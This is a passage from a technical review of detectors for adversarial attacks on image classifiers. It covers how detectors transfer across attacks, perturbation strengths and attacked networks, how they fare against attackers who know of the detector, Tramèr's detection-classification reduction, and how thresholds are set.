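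*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) presents a comparable analysis for a detector that uses frequencies. It examines three networks that enlarge images and add detail. The detector divides the spectrum of a network's output into 256 frequency bins, and Shapley values measure each bin's influence. For two of the networks, the highest frequencies mattered most, and attacks greatly increased the power there. For the third, the influential bins were spread widely, and attacks lowered the power at most high frequencies. A detector trained only on the first two networks could therefore mistake the third one's adversarial outputs for clean ones.

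A pixel map is harder to interpret than a frequency ranking because it shows where the detector is sensitive but not what pattern it responds to. If the map is bright over the sky, the detector may be responding to the perturbation or to compression noise. Comparing the maps for an adversarial image, the same photograph with random noise, and the same photograph after recompression would help distinguish the two.

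## Testing on attacks, strengths and networks absent from training

The AlexNet accuracies above are all for kinds of attack that the detector was trained on. A defender can't choose which attack an adversary uses, so the detector also needs testing on images made in other ways. The usual design is to train one detector for each condition, test every detector on every condition, and report the results in a grid. The diagonal shows how well each detector does on the condition it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it transfers to the others.

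The attack, its strength ε, the network attacked and the source of the photographs can all differ between training and testing. It's best to change only one at a time. If a detector trained on FGSM at ε = 0.03 against a ResNet-50 does badly on PGD at ε = 0.01 against a VGG-16, any of the three changes could be responsible. Testing every detector on every attack adds little computing, because testing takes far less than training. For AlexNet and the four losses, a full grid would take four training runs and 16 tests.

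When only the attack changes, the clean images stay the same, and so does the false alarm rate *F*. If the two classes are equal in size, the detection rate *D* then follows from the accuracy *A*:

$$D - F = 2A - 1$$

When half the test images are clean, a detector that misses every adversarial image from a new attack still scores about 50%. An accuracy of 75% with no false alarms means the detector missed half the adversarial images.

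### Attacks weaker than those in training

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) ran an early test of this kind in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). For each dataset, they trained a classifier, attacked it with FGSM or a targeted version of FGSM, and trained a small standalone detector on the clean images and their adversarial versions.

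| Dataset | Classifier accuracy, clean | Classifier accuracy, adversarial | Detector accuracy, clean | Detector accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |

They then tested a CIFAR-10 detector trained at ε = 0.03, changing only the strength of the attack. The grey levels below are based on an assumed scale of 0 to 1.

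| ε in the test | Largest change in grey levels | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 77 | 100.00% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 100.00% |
| 0.03 (as in training) | 8 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.30% |

The false alarm rate was 0.04% throughout, so at ε = 0.01 the detector did barely better than flagging images at random. Gong and colleagues found similar results on the other two datasets. They also report that their detectors always caught either nearly all the images from an attack or nearly none. AlexNet's 30% on cross-entropy images doesn't fit that pattern.

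The bell-curve model from the section on accuracy shows how abrupt this failure is. The rates at ε = 0.03 imply that the attack shifted the average score by about 6.8 standard deviations. If the shift were proportional to ε, it would be about 2.3 at ε = 0.01, and the detector would flag 14% of the images. It actually flagged 0.3%, which implies a shift of only 0.6. The model isn't reliable this far into the tails, but it suggests that changing the threshold wouldn't have made the detector accurate, because even the best threshold gives an accuracy of only 62% with a shift of 0.6.

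The obvious remedy is to train on weak attacks, since the detector also caught every image from attacks much stronger than those it was trained on. But Joel and colleagues' cancer-scan detectors stopped learning when the training perturbations were too small.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) found the same asymmetry with detectors attached to the classifier. They first train the classifier and freeze it. They then train a small convolutional network, on every clean image and its adversarial version, to take the activations of one of the classifier's layers and output the probability that the image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, with a 32-layer ResNet as the classifier, detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at larger ones, but those trained at a large ε did badly at smaller ones.

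Their ImageNet experiment used photographs from ten classes and a pretrained VGG-16 as the classifier. The detector, made up mainly of five convolutional layers, took as input the activations after VGG-16's fourth pooling layer. The results followed roughly the same pattern, with one exception. Against a version of BIM that limits the L2 length of the perturbation, a detector trained at a length of 400, a typical change of about one grey level per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, did no better than chance. A detector trained at a length of 1,200 reached 78% on the same weak images, so they did contain evidence of the attack that the first detector had not learned to detect.

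This test could help explain AlexNet's 59% score on cross-entropy images. If an AlexNet trained on stronger cross-entropy perturbations did clearly better on the original images, the low score would be at least partly due to a failure in training, and the coarse first layer would explain less of it.

### One attack in training, another in the test

Transfer between attacks depends on how alike their perturbations are. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on FGSM also worked on its targeted version, and the reverse, but neither kind of training carried over between FGSM and JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach. JSMA changes one pixel at a time. To choose it, the attack computes two sums for each pixel *i*, where *yₜ* is the output for the target class:

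$$a_i = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel scores *aᵢ*|*bᵢ*| if raising its value would increase the target class's output and decrease the combined output of the other classes, and zero otherwise. JSMA changes the pixel with the highest score and repeats. This alters only a few pixels, while FGSM adds a faint pattern across the whole image.

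A detector trained on a mixture of FGSM and JSMA images exceeded 99% on both, so one network could learn both patterns, and the failure came from what was missing in the training set. Gong and colleagues compare this with a classifier that fails on SVHN when trained only on CIFAR-10 but does well on both after training on both. But mixing helps only with attacks the designer thought of.

Metzen and colleagues published a full grid of results for their ImageNet detectors. Rows show the attack used in training, and columns show the attack used in testing. Each figure is the percentage of images classified correctly, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

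| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | BIM (L2) | DeepFool (L2) | DeepFool (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| BIM | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| BIM (L2) | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool (L∞) | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

The test set held only 500 photographs and their adversarial versions, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point. Gaps of a point or two could therefore be chance, but the large gaps are real. The detector trained on FGSM scored 89% on FGSM and 61% on DeepFool (L2), where its detection rate was only 22 points above its false alarm rate. A detector trained on DeepFool (L∞) never scored below 81%, and it matched the FGSM detector on FGSM.

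Ordinary BIM follows the sign of the gradient, while the L2 version follows the gradient itself and keeps the differences between pixels. AlexNet detectors trained on each version did well on that version, but the one trained on L2 images scored only 61% on ordinary BIM. Ozbulak and colleagues' sign attack differs from their other three losses in the same way. An AlexNet trained on cross-entropy images might therefore do badly on sign images, even though sign images are much easier to detect after training on them.

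Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks, and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. By a stronger attack they mean one that fools the classifier and is hard to detect. This rule is not reliable. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the L2 version of an attack worked well on the L∞ version, and vice versa, unlike detectors for the two versions of BIM above. DeepFool detectors were the best on ImageNet but did badly on other attacks on CIFAR-10, so no one could have used the CIFAR-10 results to choose which attack to train on for ImageNet.

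Newer detectors built on larger pretrained networks seem to transfer better. Zhang and colleagues tested their CLIP detector on faces with eight attacks, training it on one attack at a time. Six of the attacks are close relatives of FGSM and BIM, and a detector trained on any one of those six scored at least 99.5% on the other five. The two harder attacks were TIFGSM, which smooths the gradient before using it, and TIPIM, which is meant to hide a person's identity from face recognition. Detectors trained on one of the six related attacks scored 94.5% to 98.3% on TIPIM, and the one trained on TIFGSM scored 99.1%.

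The lowest of these scores, 94.5% after training on FGSM, came with a macro-F1 of 84.4%. About 7% of the test images were clean, according to the earlier estimate. If every error were a missed attack, macro-F1 would be 84.3%, almost exactly the published figure, so the detector probably missed about 6% of the TIPIM images and raised very few false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues report that the FGSM detector averaged 99.80% across other gradient-based attacks. That is about right for the five most similar attacks, but the average over all seven in the grid is 98.8%, and TIPIM accounts for most of the drop.

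### Sorting images by perturbation strength

Since detectors are sensitive to perturbation strength, a designer can include it in the labels. In *FAD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 16-layer residual network with four outputs: clean, and L2 perturbation lengths of 1, 2 and 8. In a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, those lengths correspond to typical changes of about 0.7, 1.3 and 5.3 grey levels per colour value.

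FAD first exaggerates fine detail. It uses a Haar wavelet transform, which separates the average of each 2 × 2 block of pixels from the differences within the block, and then doubles the differences:

$$x' = \bar{x} + 2\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where *x̄* is the block's average. For example, a block with values 100, 100, 100 and 104 has an average of 101, so it becomes 99, 99, 99 and 107.

AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients, generated the adversarial training images. The attacked network was a ResNet-34 trained on ten ImageNet classes. The training set had 3,224 photographs, each in one clean and three attacked versions, and the test set had 410 photographs.

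FAD raised no false alarms on the clean test images and missed one of the 1,230 AutoAttack images. It also flagged at least 98.3% of FGSM and PGD images at every strength, although neither attack was in its training set. It was less reliable on Carlini and Wagner's attack, flagging 71.8% of those images at a length of 2. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained each network five times and kept the best, so a single training run might do somewhat worse.

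FAD also labelled the strength correctly for at least 96.3% of the images from each attack. Its errors were all one level too low. For instance, it labelled 2.7% of the FGSM images at length 2 as length 1.

A system that predicts an attack's strength, rather than only labelling an image clean or adversarial, could choose its response accordingly, perhaps trying to repair lightly perturbed images and rejecting the rest. Yang, Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason for their design, because many defences work only over a limited range of strengths, but they didn't build a system that does this. They also didn't compare FAD with the same network trained on the same images with two labels, so the high detection rates may come from training at several strengths. Nor did they test perturbation lengths between those used in training, such as 4.

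The residual network averaged 99.6% accuracy over clean images and the three AutoAttack strengths with the doubling step, and 99.4% without it. Removing the differences, which replaces every block with its average, lowered accuracy to 95.8%, so most of the evidence survived at half the resolution. This weakens the case that AlexNet misses perturbations because its first layer samples the image too coarsely. The choice of detector network mattered more. A VGG-16 in place of the residual network averaged 49.7% without the doubling and 95.5% with it.

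FAD also flagged at least 99.2% of FGSM and PGD images made with a limit on each pixel's change, a constraint absent from its training. This result should be treated with caution because the published L2 lengths of those perturbations look wrong. Doubling ε should double the length of an FGSM perturbation, apart from clipping, but the reported average rises only from 34.7 at ε = 1/255 to 39.2 at 2/255. The greatest possible length at 1/255 is about 1.5 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Some other difference between the clean and attacked images, such as a different crop or resizing, may have entered the measurement. If the detector's inputs contained the same difference, it could also explain the high detection rates.

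### Attacks on a different network

A standalone detector can screen images for any classifier, but it may not recognise attacks on all of them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained FAD only on attacks against ResNet-34, then tested it on attacks against GoogLeNet, another convolutional network trained on the same ten classes.

| Attack and L2 length | Flagged, ResNet-34 attacked | Flagged, GoogLeNet attacked |
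|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.00% | 0.37% |
| AutoAttack, 1 | 99.76% | 0.49% |
| AutoAttack, 2 | 100.00% | 2.33% |
| AutoAttack, 8 | 100.00% | 99.75% |
| FGSM, 1 | 98.29% | 0.37% |
| FGSM, 2 | 100.00% | 0.74% |
| FGSM, 8 | 100.00% | 95.58% |
| PGD, 1 | 99.02% | 0.49% |
| PGD, 2 | 100.00% | 2.58% |
| PGD, 8 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

At the two lower strengths, changing the attacked network hurt detection far more than changing the attack did. FAD flagged FGSM images at length 1 exactly as often as clean ones.

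The result is also evidence that FAD did not learn to recognise unrounded pixel values or a difference between files. If it had, it should have flagged the weak attacks on GoogLeNet too, provided both sets of images went through the same processing. It must have learned something more specific to attacks on ResNet-34. The gradient passes back through the attacked network's filters, so a perturbation may carry a pattern that depends on them.

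Two older methods flagged more of the weak attacks on GoogLeNet, but they flagged clean images about as often. SpectralDefense, the Fourier detector of Harder and colleagues, flagged 35% of the attacked images at length 1 and 34% of the clean ones. SID, which compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second model, flagged 6.5% of the attacked images and 6.9% of the clean ones.

Attacks on a network with a different task were even harder to detect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues attacked a segmentation network with FGSM, and FAD flagged only one of the 139 adversarial images at each strength, even at length 8. After training from scratch on attacks against the segmentation network, FAD flagged 95.7% at length 1 and 99.3% at the two higher strengths. It also wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean images.

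Every adversarial image in Ozbulak and colleagues' datasets came from an attack on one ResNet-50, so their results don't show how well AlexNet, or even ResNet-152, would detect the same attacks aimed at a VGG-16. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the AlexNet detector. It would be sensible to train the detector on attacks against several networks and test it on attacks against at least one other.

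### Photographs from a different source

Changing the source of the photographs can change the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate. New clean photographs may be grainier or more heavily compressed than those in training, and the detector may flag them for that reason. The researcher should therefore attack the new photographs with the same method, strength and network as before, and report the two rates separately.

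There is little direct evidence on whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. Gong and colleagues trained a new detector for each dataset and don't report trying one on another dataset's images. The clearest sign of a problem is that the detector on frozen Qwen features, described earlier, lost precision on unfamiliar datasets. A reasonable first test for AlexNet would be to train the detector on ImageNet photographs and test it on pictures from a different collection, with the same ResNet-50 as the attacked network.

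### Replacing the protected classifier

An attached detector has an additional problem: it may stop working altogether when the defender replaces the classifier it reads.

Some attached detectors are easier to retrain because they need only clean images. One design trains a small network to predict a classifier's late activations from its earlier ones. An attack usually changes the late layers much more than the early ones, so the prediction should be poor for an adversarial image. The detector flags an image if the prediction error exceeds a threshold, which the designer can set from the errors on clean images. The training doesn't depend on any particular attack, but the detector may miss a weak attack that changes the late layers too little. A new classifier still requires a new prediction network.

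Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, instead reuse part of the old detector. Unlike a standalone detector, GraphRectify reads the protected classifier's activations, at four depths. It works as follows:

1. A small projection layer turns the activations from each depth into a vector of 128 numbers.
2. The detector measures how similar the four vectors are to one another, then mixes each vector with the others, giving more weight to similar ones.
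3. A final small network turns the mixed vectors and their similarities into a score.

When a new classifier arrives, the parts that mix the vectors and compute the score stay frozen. Only new projection layers and four small correction networks need training. If *v* is a vector from the new classifier and *u* is the matching vector from the old one for the same image, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde{v} = v + 0.1 \tanh\big(R(v, u)\big)$$

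where *R* is the correction network. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so no number in the vector can change by more than 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34, ResNet-34 with ResNet-18, and ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network. The images, all at 32 × 32 pixels, came from CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of everyday objects. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed their four test attacks to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, so the scores aren't comparable with those for ordinary attacks.

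Reusing the old detector without any adaptation gave an average AUC of 0.299. This is worse than guessing, because the detector tended to give clean images higher scores than adversarial ones. GraphRectify averaged 0.877, and a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier averaged 0.840. The difference depended on how much of the new classifier's training data was available:

| Share of training images used | GraphRectify, AUC | Trained from scratch, AUC |
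|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.850 |

Although GraphRectify is designed to reuse old knowledge, it did worse when new data were scarcest. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that 1% of the data is too little to fit the projections and corrections reliably. The gain also varied by dataset: with all the data, GraphRectify led 0.954 to 0.821 on SVHN but only 0.870 to 0.840 on STL-10. Among the replacement networks, the gain was largest for MobileNetV2, at 0.850 compared with 0.781.

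The detector trained from scratch may be a weak baseline. It stopped improving once it had 5% of the data, possibly because its training was short. Each epoch used at most 20 batches of 128 images, and training on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 lasted five epochs, so the detector processed at most 12,800 clean images, counting repeats, however many were available. GraphRectify had the same training limit on the new classifier, but some of its parts had already been trained on the old one. Longer training from scratch might close some of the gap.

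GraphRectify also has to run both the old and new classifiers on every image. An AlexNet detector doesn't need the old classifier, because its input stays the same when the protected classifier changes. But the failure on GoogLeNet suggests that the detector's owner should still attack the new classifier, measure the detection rate on those images, and fine-tune the detector again if the rate has fallen.

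## Testing against an attacker who knows of the detector

In nearly all the tests described so far, the attacker tried to fool only the protected classifier. GraphRectify is an exception, since Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed its test attacks to evade the detector too. An attacker who knows of the detector tries to fool both networks at once, and a detector that does well on ordinary attacks may do very badly on the resulting images.

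### Three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers by what they know about the detector.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | What a detector's accuracy on ordinary attacks shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | None | How well it does on the attacks and strengths in the test |
| Partly informed | What kind of detector it is and how the designer trained it, but not its weights | Very little |
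| Fully informed | Everything, including its weights | Nothing, unless the accuracy is already poor |

AlexNet's 59% to 94% in the experiments of Ozbulak and colleagues belongs entirely in the first row, and so does ResNet-152's 95% to 99%.

A detector that can't catch an attacker who is unaware of it won't catch an informed one, so a detector that fails the test in the first row will fail the other two. Passing the first test doesn't show that it would pass the others. If a detector resists a strong attack by someone with full access, as in the third row, it should also resist attackers who know less.

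The partly informed attacker matters more than usual when the detector started as a pretrained network. AlexNet's ImageNet weights are public, so anyone who knows that the detector is a fine-tuned AlexNet already has its starting point. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives some reason to worry, since attacks made against one detector mostly carried over to others from the same family of networks. Ozbulak and colleagues don't test whether attacks carry over this way with AlexNet.

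### Gong and colleagues' second-round test

Gong and colleagues tested their standalone detectors against an attacker who targets the detector. After training the detectors, they ran a second round of attacks using the detector's gradient, on both the clean test images and the adversarial images from the first round.

The detectors flagged 100% of the re-attacked adversarial images on all three datasets. They also flagged 100% of the re-attacked clean images on MNIST and SVHN, and 99% on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues conclude that their detector is robust to a second-round attack. They don't consider the flagged clean images a problem, because the detector's main purpose is to block adversarial images.

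The two results look less reassuring together. On the clean images, the second attack almost always succeeded in changing the detector's answer from "clean" to "adversarial", so the output was easy to change in that direction. One explanation for the difference is that these detectors had learned to flag any image containing the pattern that FGSM leaves. A second FGSM attack adds more of that pattern whichever way the attacker is trying to push the score, so the detector flags the result. If so, the test shows that applying FGSM again is a poor way to hide the first attack.

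The second attack had to fool only the detector, which is easier than fooling both the detector and the classifier with the same image, as a real attacker must. When an attack fails completely at the easier task, the most likely cause is that the attack is weak.

A detector resists attacks of size ε only if it catches every harmful image within ε of the original. An attack tries only one image, or a short series of them. If one gets through, the detector isn't robust, but if none does, the attack may have missed one that would. The measured detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate against the best possible attack, and if the attack tested is weak, that limit can be far above the actual rate.

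### Carlini and Wagner's results

Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods, including those of Gong and colleagues, Metzen and colleagues, and Li and Li. Attacks designed with knowledge of the detector defeated all ten.

The informed attack succeeded against Gong and colleagues' detector on every MNIST image. On average, the perturbations were only about 10% larger in L2 distance than those needed to fool the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%. Keeping the weights secret hardly helped, since a partly informed attacker still succeeded about 98% of the time. Fooling Metzen and colleagues' detector required a larger increase of 34%, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

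Some detectors did badly even when the attacker did not know of them. Carlini and Wagner trained Gong and colleagues' detector on images from their own attack. It caught 98% of new adversarial images on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it caught 70% while flagging 40% of clean images. Metzen and colleagues' detector had caught 99% of the images from simpler attacks, but it caught 81% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack while flagging 28% of clean images. Li and Li's cascade flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

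That last result doesn't directly refute Li and Li's figures for AlexNet and VGG-16, which came from ImageNet photographs and a different attack. Carlini and Wagner ran no ImageNet experiments.

### Training the detector against attacks that adapt to it

Metzen and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 detector against an attacker who knows of it. The attack was a version of BIM that uses both the classifier and the detector, with an adjustable weight on fooling each one. It could change each pixel value by at most one grey level. At some settings, the detector's accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly.

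They then trained a new detector on images that adapt to it. Ordinary training uses adversarial images made once, in advance. In the new procedure, the researcher makes them afresh for every small batch, against the detector as it stands at that moment. Each image has a 50% chance of being attacked, and the balance between the attacker's two aims varies at random. In simplified form, this training looks for detector weights φ that solve

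$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\phi(x + \delta)\Big]$$

where *L* is high when the detector wrongly passes the altered image. The inner maximum is the worst image that the attacker could submit, and the outer minimum is the detector's training. The worst image changes whenever φ changes, so the researcher has to keep searching for it.

The new detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at every setting of the attack. With about equal numbers of adversarial and clean images, that is clearly better than guessing, but a detector could reach 70% while missing half the attacks and flagging 10% of clean images.

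The main drawback of training the detector against such an attacker is the computing time. Ordinary training attacks each of 45,000 training images once, while attacking half of them in each of 20 epochs takes 450,000 attacks. Each step of these attacks also needs gradients from both the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues also worried that the detector might forget old attacks as it learned new ones, but they found that training became stable without careful tuning.

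The adaptively trained detector was tested only against the kind of attack used in its training. Carlini and Wagner describe attacking a detector trained in the ordinary way, so their result doesn't show how the adaptively trained one would have done.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, applied the same idea to six detector networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. They report significantly better detection of adaptive attacks on all three. They also argue that strengthening the detector avoids the usual loss of accuracy on clean images, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. This is true of the classifier's own accuracy, but the system as a whole still makes an error when the detector flags a clean image that the classifier labelled correctly.

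Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, measure how much adaptive training helps against a strong attacker who knows of the detector. They use a "verifier" instead of a two-class detector. It starts as a copy of the protected classifier, and they train it to give the original label even when an image is adversarial. The score is one minus the probability the verifier gives the classifier's chosen label, so a high score means the two networks disagree. They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images raise a false alarm.

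The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial images that got past each detector. In every column, the attacker tried to fool both the classifier and the detector.

| Dataset | Verifier, PGD | Four simpler detectors, PGD | Verifier, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 98.0–100 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 97.0–98.6 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 99.7–100 | 37.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training the verifier on adaptive images. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, 53.8% of attacks got past the full verifier, compared with 99.8% for one trained without adaptive images.

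The verifier was 85.7% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it was copied from. This doesn't change the system's labels. But when the verifier wrongly disagrees with the classifier on clean images, the threshold has to be higher to keep false alarms near 5%, which lets more attacks through.

The L2 results seem to show that the verifier fails on unfamiliar kinds of perturbation, but the size of the perturbation may be just as important. The PGD attack could change each value by 8/255. In a 32 × 32 colour image, this allows a maximum L2 length of

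$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.7.$$

The L2 attack had a limit of 3.0, so its perturbations could be much longer. STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96, and at that size the PGD limit allows a length of about 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the original size, the L2 attack was more tightly limited than PGD on STL-10, which would explain why the verifier did better there. Their system took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that the STL-10 images were larger.

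### The dispute over ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues disagree with Carlini and Wagner about standalone detectors. They argue that the earlier experiments used too few images and that the datasets were unsuitable, because MNIST has no colour and CIFAR-10 images are very small. ImageNet photographs are larger, and they find the perturbations in them more distinctive. They conclude that training a network to recognise adversarial images is effective on ImageNet.

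The argument is plausible for attackers who don't know of the detector. On images made with the two-class logit loss, which Carlini and Wagner's attack uses, ResNet-152 reached 97% and AlexNet only 74%. Carlini and Wagner's figures for CIFAR-10 give a balanced accuracy of only 65%. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Ozbulak and colleagues' version of the attack didn't try to keep the perturbations small, which may have made them easier to detect whatever the size of the image.

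The more serious objection was about attackers who know of the detector, and Ozbulak and colleagues didn't test any. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether a detector for large images is harder to evade.

Larger images may make the detector easier to fool. They give it more pixels in which to find a pattern, but also give the attacker more pixels to change. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny changes add up to a large effect on a classifier's output. The same applies to a detector, so an attacker who knows of it has more room to lower its score on a larger image. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work suggesting that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack than classifiers for small images.

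Running informed attacks on the ImageNet detectors themselves would settle this. The test is feasible, since Lapid and colleagues included ImageNet in their experiments, and *USAD* (2026), which describes a statistical detector, uses a PGD attack on ImageNet in which the attacker has access to both the classifier and the detector.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting a suspicious image and labelling it correctly are closer in difficulty than they seem.

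The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either gives an image a label or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image *x* at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts *x* and gives it the correct label *y*.
- For every image within ε of *x*, it either gives the label *y* or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at ε/2. Given an image *z*, which may be adversarial, the new classifier works as follows:

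1. Run the system on *z*. If it accepts, give its label.
2. If it rejects *z*, search the images within ε/2 of *z* for one that the system accepts, and give that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker changes *x* into *z* by moving it at most ε/2. If the system accepts *z*, its label must be *y*, because *z* is within ε of *x*. If the system rejects *z*, the search can't come up empty, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *z* and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image *w* instead. But *w* is at most ε/2 from *z*, and *z* is at most ε/2 from *x*, so

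$$d(x, w) \le d(x, z) + d(z, w) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The system accepted *w*, so its label must also be *y*. The new classifier is therefore right in every case. If the original system is robust on 90% of images at ε = 8/255, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at 4/255.

The search in step 2 may make the new classifier far too slow to run. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a limit of four grey levels, there are up to 9^150,528 images to check. Faster searches exist, but none is guaranteed to find an acceptable image when the system is a deep network.

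Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the new classifier needs no extra training data. The evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust by using unlimited computing power at test time. A very strong claim about a detector is therefore either wrong or implies a breakthrough in classification, which its designers usually don't mention and may have made by accident.

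To compare detectors with classifiers, Tramèr adds up the ways in which the system can fail. If *F* is the false alarm rate, *M* is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and *R* is the classifier's error rate on clean images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (F + M + R).$$

He applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier much more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have at least 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only on fixed attacks, and later work broke many of them.

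The same calculation works for ResNet-152 on the sign attack. It flagged 1% of clean images and missed 1% of adversarial ones, and a standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ImageNet photographs. If the detector's error rates held against informed attackers, the combined system would have a robust accuracy of at least 74%. The robust ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 55%, even for changes of one grey level. Ozbulak and colleagues don't give an ε for these images, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but a claim of 74% would need far better evidence than a test on fixed attacks.

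Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes this check easily. On CIFAR-10, it had a false alarm rate of 5.6% and missed 57.2% of PGD attacks, and the classifier's error rate was 7.0%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. Tramèr lists a classifier with 79% at 4/255, so the verifier's result is believable but not very strong.

The reduction doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. It also works in the other direction, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε, so a system that can reject images may be able to withstand perturbations twice as large. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255. The theorem also doesn't count against a 99% detection rate for attackers who don't know of the detector, since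 that rate isn't a claim about every image within ε.

### What a credible evaluation must report

For an AlexNet detector, or any other, a reader needs the following to judge a claim of resistance to informed attackers:

1. What the attacker knew, how large the perturbations could be, and on which pixel scale. The researcher should also check that every adversarial image stayed within the limit.
2. Results for attacks aimed at this particular detector. Images that fooled some other detector don't count as an informed test.
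3. More than one kind of attack, including at least one that played no part in training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier gave nearly identical results for PGD and two other attacks with the same limit on each pixel, but the L2 attack gave a very different picture.
4. How often the attack fooled the classifier. An attacker can always get past the detector by leaving the image alone, so Metzen and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got wrong. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did the same, and report that at least 96.4% of their targeted attacks succeeded against the classifier.
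5. Evidence that the attack was working properly. Allowing larger perturbations should make it succeed more often, and with no limit at all it should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, the detector may simply have blocked the gradient that the attack relies on, and a different attack may get through.
6. The false alarm rate at the same threshold as the detection rate, and any loss of accuracy on clean images.
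7. The robust accuracy of the classifier and detector together, next to that of the best current classifier at half the perturbation size. Tramèr's figures are from 2021, so a new evaluation should use more recent ones.

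## Setting the threshold and handling flagged images

A score threshold of 0.5 suits a test set where half the images are adversarial. In ordinary use nearly all images are clean, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Choosing a threshold on clean images

Researchers usually set the threshold by fixing the false alarm rate on clean images and accepting whatever detection rate results, because clean images are plentiful and future attacks are unknown. They score clean images not used in training, sort the scores, and place the threshold so that only the chosen share lies above it. With 2,500 images and a target of 1%, 25 scores lie above the threshold. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses targets of 1% and 5% for detectors of this kind.

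A threshold that meets a target false alarm rate on one set of clean images may miss it on the next. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare a classifier's output before and after simplifying the image, for example by smoothing it, and flag the image if the output changes a lot. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it. On new clean images, the false alarm rate was 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet. They used only about 450 clean ImageNet photographs to set the threshold and 450 to check it, so chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. They also chose the combination of filters that detected the most attacks, which favours combinations whose threshold happens to be too low.

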